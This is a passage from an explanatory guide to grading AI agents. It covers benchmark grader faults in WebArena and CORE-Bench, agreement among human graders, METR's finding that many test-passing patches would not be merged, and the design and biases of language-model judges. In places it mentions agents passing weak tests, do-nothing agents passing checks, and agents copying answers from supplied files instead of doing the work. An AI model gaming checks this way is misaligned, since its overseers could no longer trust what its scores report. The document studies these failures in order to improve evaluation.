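Zhu and colleagues fixed both CVE-Bench faults themselves. They caution that their findings apply to the benchmarks as they stood at the time. Whether an OSWorld or KernelBench score is affected therefore depends on the version and the date of the run. Sierra has corrected many τ-bench tasks, but correcting an answer key doesn't by itself stop an agent that does nothing from passing.

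WebArena has had the most thorough repair. *WebArena Verified* re-examined all 812 tasks, corrected answer keys and unclear instructions, and added checks of the underlying data for tasks that change it. It replaced substring matching with comparisons suited to the type of answer, such as a date or a price. The project also removed the language-model judge, as ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* explains. The developers wrote the expected format into each task or reworded the request so that a program could check the answer. On the one baseline agent they tested, the new version reduced false fails by about 11%.

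According to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, the repaired graders can work from a recording of the browser's network traffic, so developers can regrade a trial without running the websites again. But for some tasks, the graders now require a specific request from the browser. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) reports on an agent called Baya, which works through programming interfaces instead of a browser's buttons. Baya can publish a requested forum post, but the grader doesn't count this as a success because the browser never sent the expected request. For these tasks, the researchers went back to checking the website's state. Another group couldn't run 23 of the 812 tasks because those tasks required a copy of Wikipedia that was no longer available to download, according to *Web$hell* (2026).

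Many researchers still use the old graders. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks in four set-ups, then had people review every trial that the original grader had failed. The reviewers changed a verdict only if the evidence showed that the agent had met the task's requirements. They found 9 to 14 extra successes per set-up, which raised the score by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. In the worst case, the grader had missed almost a quarter of the successes. Common causes were strict formatting requirements, changes to a website that the final check overlooked, and agents that reached the right result but then ended the trial in a way the grader didn't accept.

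These false fails also distorted a comparison between action limits. With the same memory aid, GPT-5.5 passed 49 tasks when it could take 15 actions but only 43 when it could take 25, which made the higher limit look harmful. After the review, the totals were 58 and 57.

This is compatible with the earlier finding that WebArena's scores were too high, because Gan and colleagues reviewed only the failures. Their corrections could only raise the score, and any false passes among the original 43 to 51 remain uncorrected.

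### CORE-Bench: from 42% to 95%

In the hardest version of CORE-Bench, the agent gets the code, data and basic instructions that accompany a published paper. It has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the results, such as the accuracy of a model. The grader compares each answer with a key.

In late 2025 the team behind Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench with their own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and reported a score of 42%. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then told them that the model did far better with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the team's account from that December, reports that the model scored 78% with Claude Code and the original grader. Carlini had also noticed grading errors. The team regraded eight affected tasks by hand, marked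 all eight correct, and dropped a ninth because it relied on a dataset that was no longer online. These changes raised the score to 95%.

Rigid number matching caused some of the errors. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of another run 95% of the time. For three runs with mean m and standard deviation s, the standard formula is:

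m ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3) ≈ m ± 4.97s

This works when results vary from run to run. The interval narrows as the runs agree more closely, so the tolerance was tightest for the papers with the most consistent results. If all three runs give exactly the same number, then s = 0, the interval is a single point, and an answer that differs in the tenth decimal place fails.

Other tasks were ambiguous, and the grader marked reasonable interpretations of the question as wrong. The model also sometimes used a correct method that differed slightly from the one the team expected. Nobody had noticed these problems earlier because the best agents scored around 20% when the benchmark came out, and most of them failed long before they had an answer to grade.

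The scaffold change added 36 of the 53 points and the grading and task fixes added the other 17, but this split depends on the order in which the changes were made. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) built a corrected version with 39 tasks, CORE-Bench v1.1. On it, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89.7% with Claude Code and 82.1% with CORE-Agent, a gap of about 8 points rather than 36. Perhaps the old tasks and grader had penalised CORE-Agent more heavily. But the new version also has ten new tasks, the two scaffolds ran with different time limits and reasoning settings, and with only 39 tasks the margins of error overlap. It is therefore unclear how much each change contributed, but the grader can't account for the whole gain, because the score nearly doubled before anyone changed a verdict.

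The scaffold's effect also varied with the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 44% with CORE-Agent and 62% with Claude Code, while the older Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower with Claude Code. The leaderboard team suspected that Anthropic had tuned its newer models to work with its own scaffold, but said they weren't sure. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page now mentions the new scaffold and the manual grading, which readers need to know about before comparing the 95% with older entries.

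Nadgir and colleagues later searched the transcripts more systematically, using language models to flag suspicious trials and then checking them by hand. They found errors in 15 of the original 45 tasks: seven had grading errors, four could not be reliably solved by any agent, three had faulty or unclear questions, and one had a wrong key. In 20 tasks, they also found that an agent could easily get the answer from files that came with the paper, without reproducing anything. The original grader was thus both too strict and too lenient. The 95% corrected for some false fails, but it may still have included passes that were weak evidence of the ability to reproduce research.

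The corrected grader allows for tiny differences at the edges of the interval, using the default tolerance of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. That tolerance is about one part in 100,000, which is too small to cover every rounding difference. In Anthropic's example, "96.12" and "96.124991" differ by about five times that much. Nadgir and colleagues added a separate rounding rule for answers with more digits than the key. They also accept several answers for some tasks, and treat a true-or-false answer the same way whether the agent returns it as text or as a logical value.

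### When to use code, and how to check it

Code is the right choice when the developer can state success as a condition on something the grader can read, and can list the acceptable results. Refunding the right amount on the right order qualifies, as does fixing a bug when the correct behaviour is clearly described. Developers can often reword other tasks so that they qualify, as ServiceNow did with WebArena. But if rewording would remove the part that mattered, such as explaining a decision to an upset customer, it is more useful to keep the original task and have a judge grade it, even imperfectly.

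To reduce false passes from thin tests, developers can measure coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. They should also measure it on the agent's patch. In the seaborn example, the project's test ran the curve-fitting function, so coverage of the original code might have looked fine, but coverage of the patch would have shown that no test reached the branch that raised the error. Coverage shows only which code ran, not whether the inputs were demanding, so the tests also need varied inputs. Removing x and y values from different rows would have exposed the flaw in the seaborn patch, and KernelBench needed inputs with different shapes, memory layouts and ranges of numbers, including some that change the output.

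An easy way to test state checks and answer matching is to run one agent that does nothing and another that outputs everything it can find. If either agent passes a task, that task needs a stricter check. Of the ten benchmarks in the audit, only GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, had published a result for anything resembling a trivial agent.

False fails are harder to find with a weak agent, because it rarely produces a correct solution that the grader could wrongly reject. The best available agent's failures are therefore the most useful to read, and developers should repeat the review when a better agent becomes available.

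Repeat runs expose unstable tests and answers, but a handful isn't enough. A test that fails at random 5% of the time will pass three runs in a row 86% of the time, and twenty in a row 36% of the time. In one CORE-Bench task, all three original runs gave the same answer. Nadgir and colleagues became suspicious when several agents failed the task without any visible mistake. They ran the code twice more and found that the answer changed from run to run.

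## Human graders and how far they agree

Two people may read the same transcript and reach opposite verdicts. Developers who use human grades to check and correct automated graders therefore need to know how reliable the human grades are.

### How people grade a trial

Graders have to be able to recognise good work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, used experts to grade work from their own occupation. For changes to a software project, the natural graders are its maintainers, who decide which changes to merge (add to the official code).

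Crowd workers cost less than experts but know less about the job. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, would use outside graders only for tasks that need no knowledge of the product, such as checking whether an email address is valid. They advise most companies to let one expert decide. For a customer support agent, that could be the head of customer service. This is practical advice from people who teach evaluation, with no experiment to support it. One expert's grades also can't show where experts would disagree. If the head of customer service misreads the refund policy, every grade that depends on the policy will contain the same mistake.

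Human graders see different evidence depending on the task. GDPval's experts saw the request, the reference files and the finished documents, but not how the documents were produced. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students watched a video of each trial on a phone and could inspect every screenshot, action and piece of the agent's reasoning. Husain and Shankar recommend showing graders the resulting email or database change next to the transcript.

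Human graders and a judge need the same evidence if developers want to compare their grades. Otherwise, a disagreement might only mean that one side had seen more. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, gave three experts exactly what its judge received, including the judge's instructions and a list of database changes.

Blinding means hiding information that could bias the grader. The MM-ToolSandBox experts didn't know the judge's verdicts. *LocalLSTC* (2026), a study of agents that operate software through its on-screen interface, also hid which method had produced each trial. Blinding often works only partly. GDPval's researchers removed model names from the files, but graders could still have recognized OpenAI's models by their many em dashes, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok.

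When several people grade, Husain and Shankar recommend that someone first draft definitions of pass and fail, with examples. Each grader then labels the same trials alone, and the team measures agreement. The graders discuss their differences, revise the criteria and repeat the process until agreement is consistently high. The team has to measure agreement on the grades people gave before the discussion, because grades given afterwards are no longer independent.

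The team also needs a final grade for each disputed trial. The students in the mobile study discussed each one until they agreed on a grade. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use computers, dropped the 6 trials, out of 216, on which its two graders disagreed. Dropping six makes little difference, but a team that drops a quarter of its trials has removed most of the hard cases, and any judge it tests on the rest will look better than it is.

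### Pass or fail, scales and comparisons

Husain and Shankar prefer pass-or-fail grades to a scale from 1 to 5. Graders disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, they choose the middle to avoid a decision, and a team needs more trials to detect a change in the average. Husain and Shankar would measure partial progress with separate yes-or-no checks, for example by checking an answer for each of five expected facts and counting how many it includes.

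A scale can still show how close rejected work came to being acceptable, which a verdict alone can't. METR (2026) asked software maintainers whether they would merge a patch and how close it was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. They accepted only 68% of a set of patches written by people, but their average rating for that set was about 90%, so many of the rejected patches must have been close to acceptable.

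In a side-by-side comparison, the grader chooses the better of two pieces of work or calls a tie. GDPval uses this method to compare a model's work with a human professional's. Nobody has to define "good enough", and the researchers can replace the human's work with something better once models usually win.

But a comparison doesn't show whether the losing work was usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to look again at some of the comparisons GPT-5 had lost. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". The experts rated roughly 29% as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic, meaning that using the work could have caused real harm. All of these count as losses in the win rate, but a developer deciding whether to use the model would care about the difference between them.

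Comparing long documents also takes a lot of time. Each comparison in GDPval took over an hour. The main results used three attempts at each of 220 tasks and three graders per attempt, or 1,980 comparisons per model. If graders did each comparison separately, that is about 2,000 hours of expert time for each model.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of trials on which two graders give the same verdict. This share can be high even if the graders have no common standard, because two graders who each pass nearly everything will agree on most trials.

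*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Write p₀ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected if each grader kept the same pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. Then:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Suppose two managers, A and B, grade 100 trials of the refund agent:

| | B passes | B fails |
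|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 70 | 10 |
| **A fails** | 10 | 10 |

Two graders grade the same 100 trials, and each passes 80 and fails 20. They agree on 80 trials, so their observed agreement, p₀, is 0.80. By chance, both would pass a trial with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the expected agreement, pₑ, is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

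The table also shows that each manager found 20 failures, but they agreed on only 10. This matters if the shop wants to use the grades to find bad refunds, because each manager passed half of the cases that the other failed.

Kappa also depends on how common successes are. If the managers had both passed 40 trials, both failed 40, and each passed 10 that the other failed, they would again agree on 80%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6. Studies should therefore report the pass rates along with kappa or, better, the whole table. For three or more graders, researchers use Fleiss' kappa, a related measure. *TRACE* (2026) uses it to check its labels for failures in work shared between people and AI.

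Published agreement figures for agent work vary widely. One of the highest is from *ClawTrack* (2026), where three professionals scored individual turns of an agent's work against rubrics written for each task.

| Study | What people graded | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| LPS-Bench | Whether a trial was safe, unsafe or failed to run | 97% (210 of 216) |
| Mobile agent study | Success or failure of a trial | 88.4% |
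| ClawTrack | Four aspects of each turn | κ = 0.874 |
| LocalLSTC | Whether a trial contained any control failure | κ = 0.751 |
| GDPval | Which of two pieces of work was better | 70.8%, with half credit when only one grader called a tie |

The percentages and kappas aren't directly comparable. In the mobile study, 52.8% of the final labels were successes. If each grader passed about that share, chance agreement was about 50% and kappa about 0.77, close to LocalLSTC's. As one would expect, the graders with specific written criteria agreed more than the GDPval experts, who judged which work was better overall. But the jobs also differed greatly in length and difficulty.

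### What people find in code that passes its tests

METR has twice compared automated tests with human review of code. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real jobs from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. METR graded the agent's code with the developers' tests, which the agent couldn't see. METR's staff then judged whether the project could merge the code without substantial extra work.

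The agent passed the tests in 38% of trials, with a margin of error of 19 points. The staff reviewed 15 trials, including four that had passed, and found none of them ready to merge. All four passing trials lacked adequate new tests, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one didn't implement the main function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these four mergeable, about a third of the time the original jobs took.

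Four passing trials are too few for a reliable rate, and METR's staff aren't maintainers of those projects. METR fixed both problems in its 2026 study by having four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in SWE-bench Verified, review 296 patches by five AI models. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. It asked them to review as they normally would, but to ignore missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any.

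The main analysis covers patches that passed the benchmark's tests, and counts any patch that failed them as a rejection. In a small check of failed patches, the tests had rejected a valid solution on only 1 of 27 tasks.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches written by people, which the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted on 34% of tasks gets 50%. On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards, with a standard error of 2.7 for the adjusted gap. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

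The adjustment treats every rejection of a human patch as a mistake by the reviewer, and assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches equally often. If some of the human patches really were poor, dividing by 0.68 overstates how well the models did. But maintainers may also have recognised patches that were already in their project and accepted them too easily, in which case 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

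The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the reported bug or broke other code, and those are false passes by any standard. They rejected others that worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. These are also false passes if the score is supposed to predict whether a project could use the patch, but not if the task only asked for a working fix, because then the maintainers applied an extra requirement. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the quality problems. The agents also had no chance to revise their patches after review, which human developers normally get.

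The gap also varied by project, from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest. METR had only one maintainer from pytest, so it's unclear whether the project has higher standards or the reviewer was unusually strict. Scikit-learn had two maintainers, but METR divided the patches between them instead of having both grade the same ones. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the result may not hold for later models.

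### Disagreement between experts in GDPval

GDPval's agreement figure needs some care because its graders could call a tie. Write H = 1 if a grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders of the same work:

agreement = average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Opposite choices count as 0, and a tie against a clear preference counts as 0.5. Average agreement was 70.8%. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't report kappa because they considered it less suitable for ordered scores. But if two graders chose at random with the same overall preferences, they would agree at least 50% of the time by this formula. The agreement beyond chance is therefore at most (0.708 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.42.

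The graders agreed most about the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that these models' work is easier to tell from a professional's and less likely to win the comparison. A low win rate raises agreement even if the graders read no more carefully. If each grader prefers the human's work 90% of the time, they'll agree on 82% of comparisons by chance alone. As models get closer to professionals, raw agreement should fall, and that wouldn't mean the graders had become worse.

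When experts re-examined GPT-5's losses, they judged the model's work to be better in about 23% of their ratings. A single comparison is therefore weak evidence about one piece of work, though an average over nearly 2,000 comparisons is much steadier because random errors partly cancel.

Averaging experts' judgements doesn't remove preferences they share. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Claude came first overall, with experts judging 47.6% of its work as good as the human's or better. Experts who cared less about layout might have ranked the two models differently.

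### Criteria that change during grading

Graders can also disagree with their own earlier verdicts. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners grade a language model's output and build automatic checks from their grades. The model had to pick up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and describe each. This is simpler than most agent tasks, but the graders still changed their minds about what counted as good, which the researchers call *criteria drift*.

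Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people first required everything the model picked to be a proper noun. After seeing how often it broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most of the picks be proper nouns. Another participant hadn't considered whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

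One participant twice gave a failing grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Those failing grades would look reliable in an agreement study, though they no longer reflected the grader's opinion.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because people adapt them to the outputs they are grading. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after reading outputs, but raises the question of whether this is real learning or overfitting to those outputs. The hashtag case looks like learning, since the grader noticed a question that the rule had left open. The proper-noun case is more worrying because the graders lowered the standard to suit the model's usual output, and a second model that followed the original rule would get no credit for it.

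Developers can reduce this problem by letting criteria change during a pilot, preferably on trials from several agents. They should then freeze the criteria, regrade the pilot trials and use new trials for the final measurement. Shankar and colleagues compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme after reading some of the essays and then regrade the first ones.

### When disagreement points to the task

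Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict, which makes the person who wrote the task responsible for agreement. In its guide, Anthropic also asks whether the experts could pass the task themselves, and warns that vague rubrics lead to inconsistent grades. Suppose the refund agent sends the $60 but also promises the customer a discount that the shop doesn't offer. One manager passes the trial because the customer got the refund, and another fails it because of the promise. Both read carefully, but the task doesn't specify whether a false promise is a failure, so more training for the graders won't resolve the disagreement.

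A task's instructions can be clear about what the agent should do but unclear about how to grade the result. GDPval's graders rated 89% of its tasks as well specified, but their overall agreement was only 71%. If they had always agreed on those tasks and agreed only half the time on the other 11%, overall agreement would have been about 94%. Most of the disagreement must therefore have come from tasks that the graders considered clear. A request can specify exactly what a report should contain without specifying whether a wrong figure matters more than an ugly page, so the grader has to decide that alone.

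The pattern of disagreements can help a developer find their cause. If one manager is stricter on nearly every task, the two are probably using different standards. In the kappa example, the disagreements split evenly, so neither manager was stricter overall. If those 20 disagreements came from three or four tasks, the developer should rewrite those tasks or their criteria before blaming the managers. If the disagreements were scattered and each manager changed some verdicts on a second reading, carelessness or fatigue would be a more likely cause.

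## Graders that are language models

If two managers interpret a criterion differently, it is also ambiguous to a language model. A model used as a judge still returns a verdict, so people never see a disagreement they could investigate. Much of the work in building a judge therefore goes into choosing its evidence and wording its criteria.

### One call to a judge

Suppose the shop wants to know whether its refund agent told the customer the truth. When the trial ends, the harness puts the agent's messages and the refund record in a prompt with the criterion and the allowed verdicts. The judge compares the messages with the record, writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict in a fixed format, which the harness stores. The reasoning should come before the verdict because a language model produces text in order, and reasoning written afterwards can only justify a verdict already given.

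The evidence limits what the judge can find out:

| Evidence | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's final message | Whether the explanation was clear and polite | Whether the shop sent any money |
| The final state of the environment | The amount, the order and the refund's status | Whether the agent verified the customer first |
| Screenshots, if the agent works through a screen | What the agent could see at each step | What the site stored without displaying it |
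| The whole transcript | The order of the steps, and which policy the agent read | Changes that no message or tool result mentions |

A judge can be given too much evidence or too little. The judge that comes with WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks, receives a trial's screenshots together in one call. Rosset and colleagues argue that this makes it hard for the model to find the relevant information, and that the problem grows with the length of the trial. A judge that receives only the last few screenshots has less to search, but the one it needs may not be among them.

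Missing evidence can also produce false passes. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI gave a judge a financial memo that they knew to be perfect, but the memo scored only 0.5. The software that prepared the evidence had extracted the text and tables but left out the charts. The judge had marked the chart items as correct even though it wrote that it could not verify them. With a vision model to read the charts, the memo scored 0.98. The repaired judge also detected that a model had drawn a loss as a gain. This is one memo, but the remedy is easy. Before using a judge, someone should open the exact prompt it receives and check that the evidence is there.

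### A rubric for the refund task

Code can check that the agent verified the customer and refunded $60 on the right order. This leaves the conversation, for which a short rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Evidence | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund details | Agent's messages, refund record | Every amount, payment method and status the agent stated matches the record | Any of them contradicts the record |
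| Shop policy | Agent's messages, policy text | The policy supports every other promise and rule the agent stated | The agent promised or described something the policy doesn't support |
| Timing, if the customer asked about it | Conversation | The agent answered the question | The agent ignored the question |
| Empathy | Conversation | The agent acknowledged the broken kettle and the customer's frustration | The agent ignored the complaint or blamed the customer |

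The harness calls the judge once per criterion and sends only the evidence listed for that criterion. The judge answers "Pass", "Fail" or "Unknown" and quotes the line it based the verdict on.

Anthropic recommends the "Unknown" option to keep a judge from inventing an answer when it lacks information. In Scale's memo test, the option might have exposed the missing charts immediately. It only helps if the harness flags "Unknown" results for investigation. Counting them as passes brings back the false passes, while failing them penalizes the agent for a gap in the evidence.

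When each call grades only one criterion, a warm apology can't influence the verdict on the refund details, because that call covers only those details. Anthropic also recommends this separation, but reports no experiment on it. Grading this way takes four calls instead of one.

The criteria also shouldn't overlap. If the agent says "$50" when it refunded $60, it should lose credit once, under refund details. Overlap can inflate scores as well. Shi and colleagues describe a task in which the agent had to produce a spreadsheet, a report and a slide deck, and the rubric gave credit for the same figures in all three.

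The criterion in Anthropic's sketch of the task was simply that the agent "showed empathy". The version here names behaviour that a judge can identify, which should make the judge's verdicts more consistent, but it also lets a formulaic apology pass. A company that cares about sincerity would need to include examples of good and bad apologies in the judge's prompt, and would probably need some human grading.

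### A tree of criteria for long tasks

A task that takes days needs more than four grading criteria. In OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), agents have to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, without the original code. A human expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, so the researchers built a tree-shaped rubric for each paper. The root covers whether the agent reproduced the paper's core contributions, the branches divide this into smaller results, and each leaf is a single requirement that the judge passes or fails.

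The rubric writers kept dividing requirements until they estimated that an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. This produced 8,316 of these smallest requirements, called leaves, or about 416 per paper. Each paper's rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of that paper's authors.

A leaf scores 1 or 0. The score of any other node v is the weighted average of its children c:

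s(v) = Σ w(c) s(c) / Σ w(c)

The weights w reflect importance rather than difficulty. Suppose a paper has a main result with weight 2 and a side result with weight 1. For the main result, the agent wrote the right code (weight 1) and ran it (weight 1), but the numbers didn't match the paper's (weight 2), so this branch scores 0.5. The side result is perfect and scores 1. The total is (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 3, or 67%, although the agent failed to reproduce the paper's main finding. The total measures how much of the work the agent completed, so a developer who wants to know whether it reproduced the main finding would need to check the leaf for matching the paper's numbers.

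The judge reads different files for each of the three types of leaf. For code leaves, it reads the source files. For execution leaves, it also reads the log of a fresh run, which the harness does on a new machine after the agent finishes. For result leaves, it reads the log and the output files but not the source code. The fresh run helps separate real results from numbers the agent wrote into a file beforehand. However, for all three types, the judge can also read the project's documentation, which the agent wrote itself.

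The judge grades each leaf requirement separately. It receives the paper, the whole rubric and the requirement, then ranks the submission's files by relevance and reads the top ten. Grading a submission with o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, cost about $66, far less than paying an expert to do it. Starace and colleagues found the judge reasonably accurate, but less accurate than an expert.

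A cheaper version of the benchmark grades only the code leaves, without running the code. For one agent, its scores correlated weakly with the full scores (r = 0.48), so having a judge read the code is a poor substitute for running it.

### References, votes and tools

A judge can use a reference answer instead of a rubric and decide whether the agent's answer means the same thing. The judge doesn't have to work out the answer, and it can accept "sixty dollars" where a string match would accept only "$60.00". But it tends to reject correct answers that differ in meaning from the reference, and any mistake in the reference carries over to the verdict.

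Verdicts can also change when nothing else does. Shi and colleagues gave Scale's production judge three identical copies of one output, and it returned scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. A common remedy is to ask several times and take the majority verdict, or the median if the judge returns a number. If each call is right with probability p and the errors are independent, the majority of three calls is right with probability:

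p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.8, this is about 0.90. But one model's errors on the same prompt are rarely independent. Voting reduces random variation but does little about errors the calls share. For example, if the prompt leaves out the charts, all three calls lack the same evidence. Calls to different models may share fewer errors, but they would still lack the charts.

Shi and colleagues prefer to use code instead of the judge for anything that must be exactly reproducible, such as a count or a format check. When they converted rubric items to code, the code agreed with the judge on 99.5% of the items the judge had passed, a figure that excludes the items the judge had failed.

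A judge can also be an agent with tools to query the refunds table, open a spreadsheet or run a program, which let it look for evidence that the harness didn't include. Starace and colleagues cite earlier work in which such judges were more accurate than ordinary ones on certain tasks. Agent judges are slower, and they may inspect different things and reach different verdicts from one run to the next. They should also work on a copy of the environment, because a judge with tools could change the state it is grading.

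### Position, length and model family

Judges that compare two answers side by side are prone to three known biases. *Position bias* is a preference for whichever answer comes first (or second), *length bias* a preference for the longer one, and *family bias* a preference for answers from the judge's own family of models. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) defines all three as a gap between the judge's confidence and what people actually prefer. Let Y be 1 if a person prefers the first answer and 0 otherwise, and let f be the judge's stated confidence that the person does. For a group g of comparisons, such as those where the first answer is longer:

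bias(g) = the largest value of |average of (Y − f)| within g, over bands of f

If the judge is about 80% confident in the first answer across a set of comparisons, but people prefer that answer in only 60% of them, the bias in that confidence band is 0.2. Measuring each band separately matters because overconfidence in one band could cancel underconfidence in another in an overall average.

The study used Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta, to judge pairs of chat answers from five datasets. It compared several remedies:

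- asking twice with the order swapped and averaging the two answers;
- interleaving the two texts so that neither comes first;
- estimating what the judge would have preferred if both answers were equally long;
- CallM, a new method that learns from human preferences where the judge's confidence is systematically wrong and corrects it.

CallM reduced the median error by about 64% for position bias, 60% for length bias and 46% for family bias, compared with 36%, 22% and 31% for the best of the older remedies. It also raised the judge's accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average. However, CallM needs human preferences to learn from, and its advantage was largest on datasets with tens of thousands of comparisons. On a dataset of about 3,000, swapping and interleaving both worked better than CallM against position bias. A team with a few hundred graded trials should probably start by swapping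 the order.

The definition is statistical, so it doesn't show that length caused a wrong verdict, because longer answers may also differ from shorter ones in other ways. The experiments also cover chat answers rather than agent trials. A judge that grades one trial against a rubric can't favour an answer for its position, but it could still favour a long report or the work of its own model family. Using a judge from a different family than the agents avoids having a model grade its own work, as GPT-5 did with its customer-service trials in the Amadeus study.

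### The Universal Verifier

The most detailed published account of building a judge for agents comes from Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft. Their Universal Verifier is the judge mentioned earlier that scores process and outcome separately on web tasks. It works in stages:

1. One call writes a rubric from the task alone. Another checks whether any criteria depend on each other.
2. A call scores the rubric from the agent's text and actions, without screenshots.
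3. A model rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion. For each criterion, the verifier keeps the few most relevant screenshots and extracts the evidence from them.
4. The verifier drops criteria that turned out not to apply, and corrects any assumptions in the rubric that the screenshots contradict.
5. It scores the rubric again with the visual evidence. If a screenshot and the agent's account disagree, the screenshot counts.
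6. Separate calls look for side effects that nobody requested, decide the outcome and classify the agent's errors.

A trial with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 calls, most of them in parallel. The final scoring covers the whole rubric in one call, although Anthropic advises using a separate call for each criterion. Separate calls are therefore a sensible default, but a good judge doesn't require them.

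Rosset, the lead researcher, developed the verifier over 32 experiments in three weeks. Its agreement with human grades, measured by kappa, rose from near zero to about 0.7. By an informal estimate, better rubrics accounted for about half of the gain, and the study has no breakdown of the rest.

Most of the rubric changes stopped the verifier from penalising agents unfairly. Early rubrics contained "phantom criteria", requirements that the user never mentioned. In one task, the agent had to find a live music event in Nashville and then songs by the performers on Spotify. The old rubric also required ticket information and links, so the agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without those items, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

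Another change to the rubric stopped the grader from deducting points several times for one mistake. An agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest surname and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The new rubric deducts points for the wrong name but gives credit for correctly looking up Timberlake's net worth. This measures the process fairly, but the outcome is still a failure because the user gets the wrong answer.

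Rosset and colleagues also separated writing the rubric from scoring it. When one model call did both, it tended to write criteria that fitted whatever the agent had done. Finally, they made some criteria conditional. If a user asks for the price of a window seat on a direct flight and no such flight exists, the price criterion doesn't count toward the points earned or the points available.

They tested it against the WebVoyager judge and WebJudge, another judge for web agents. The table shows outcome verdicts on 140 trials that in-house experts graded. The false-pass rate is the share of true failures that the judge passed, and the false-fail rate is the share of true successes that it failed.

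| Judge | Model | Kappa | False-pass rate | False-fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-4o | 0.53 | 36% | 12% |
| Universal Verifier | o4-mini | 0.59 | 15% | 25% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% |

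Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design, because giving the older judges a better model helped only modestly. This seems right for kappa, since the Universal Verifier beats both of them even when it runs on GPT-4o. But reducing false passes to 1% took both the new design and a better model. With GPT-4o, the new design still passed 36% of failures, while switching WebVoyager to GPT-5.2 cut its rate from 45% to 10% with no change in design.

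The false fail rate is also high. If an agent truly succeeded in 60% of its trials, the verifier with GPT-5.2 would pass only about 41% of them. When GPT-5.1 scored the rubrics that GPT-5.2 had written, kappa rose to 0.74, with 12% false passes and 14% false fails, so the verifier would pass about 56% of the same agent's trials. That version would be better for estimating the success rate, while the stricter one makes more sense when a pass has to be trustworthy.

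The verifier was developed and tested on the same 140 trials, so these figures may overstate its performance. A second set of 106 trials, graded by outside annotators, is a better test. The annotators first graded each trial without seeing the verifier's verdict, then saw its reasoning and could revise their grades. Against the final grades, kappa for the outcome was 0.58, similar to the 0.53 to 0.57 between two annotators. On this basis, Rosset and colleagues say that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other.

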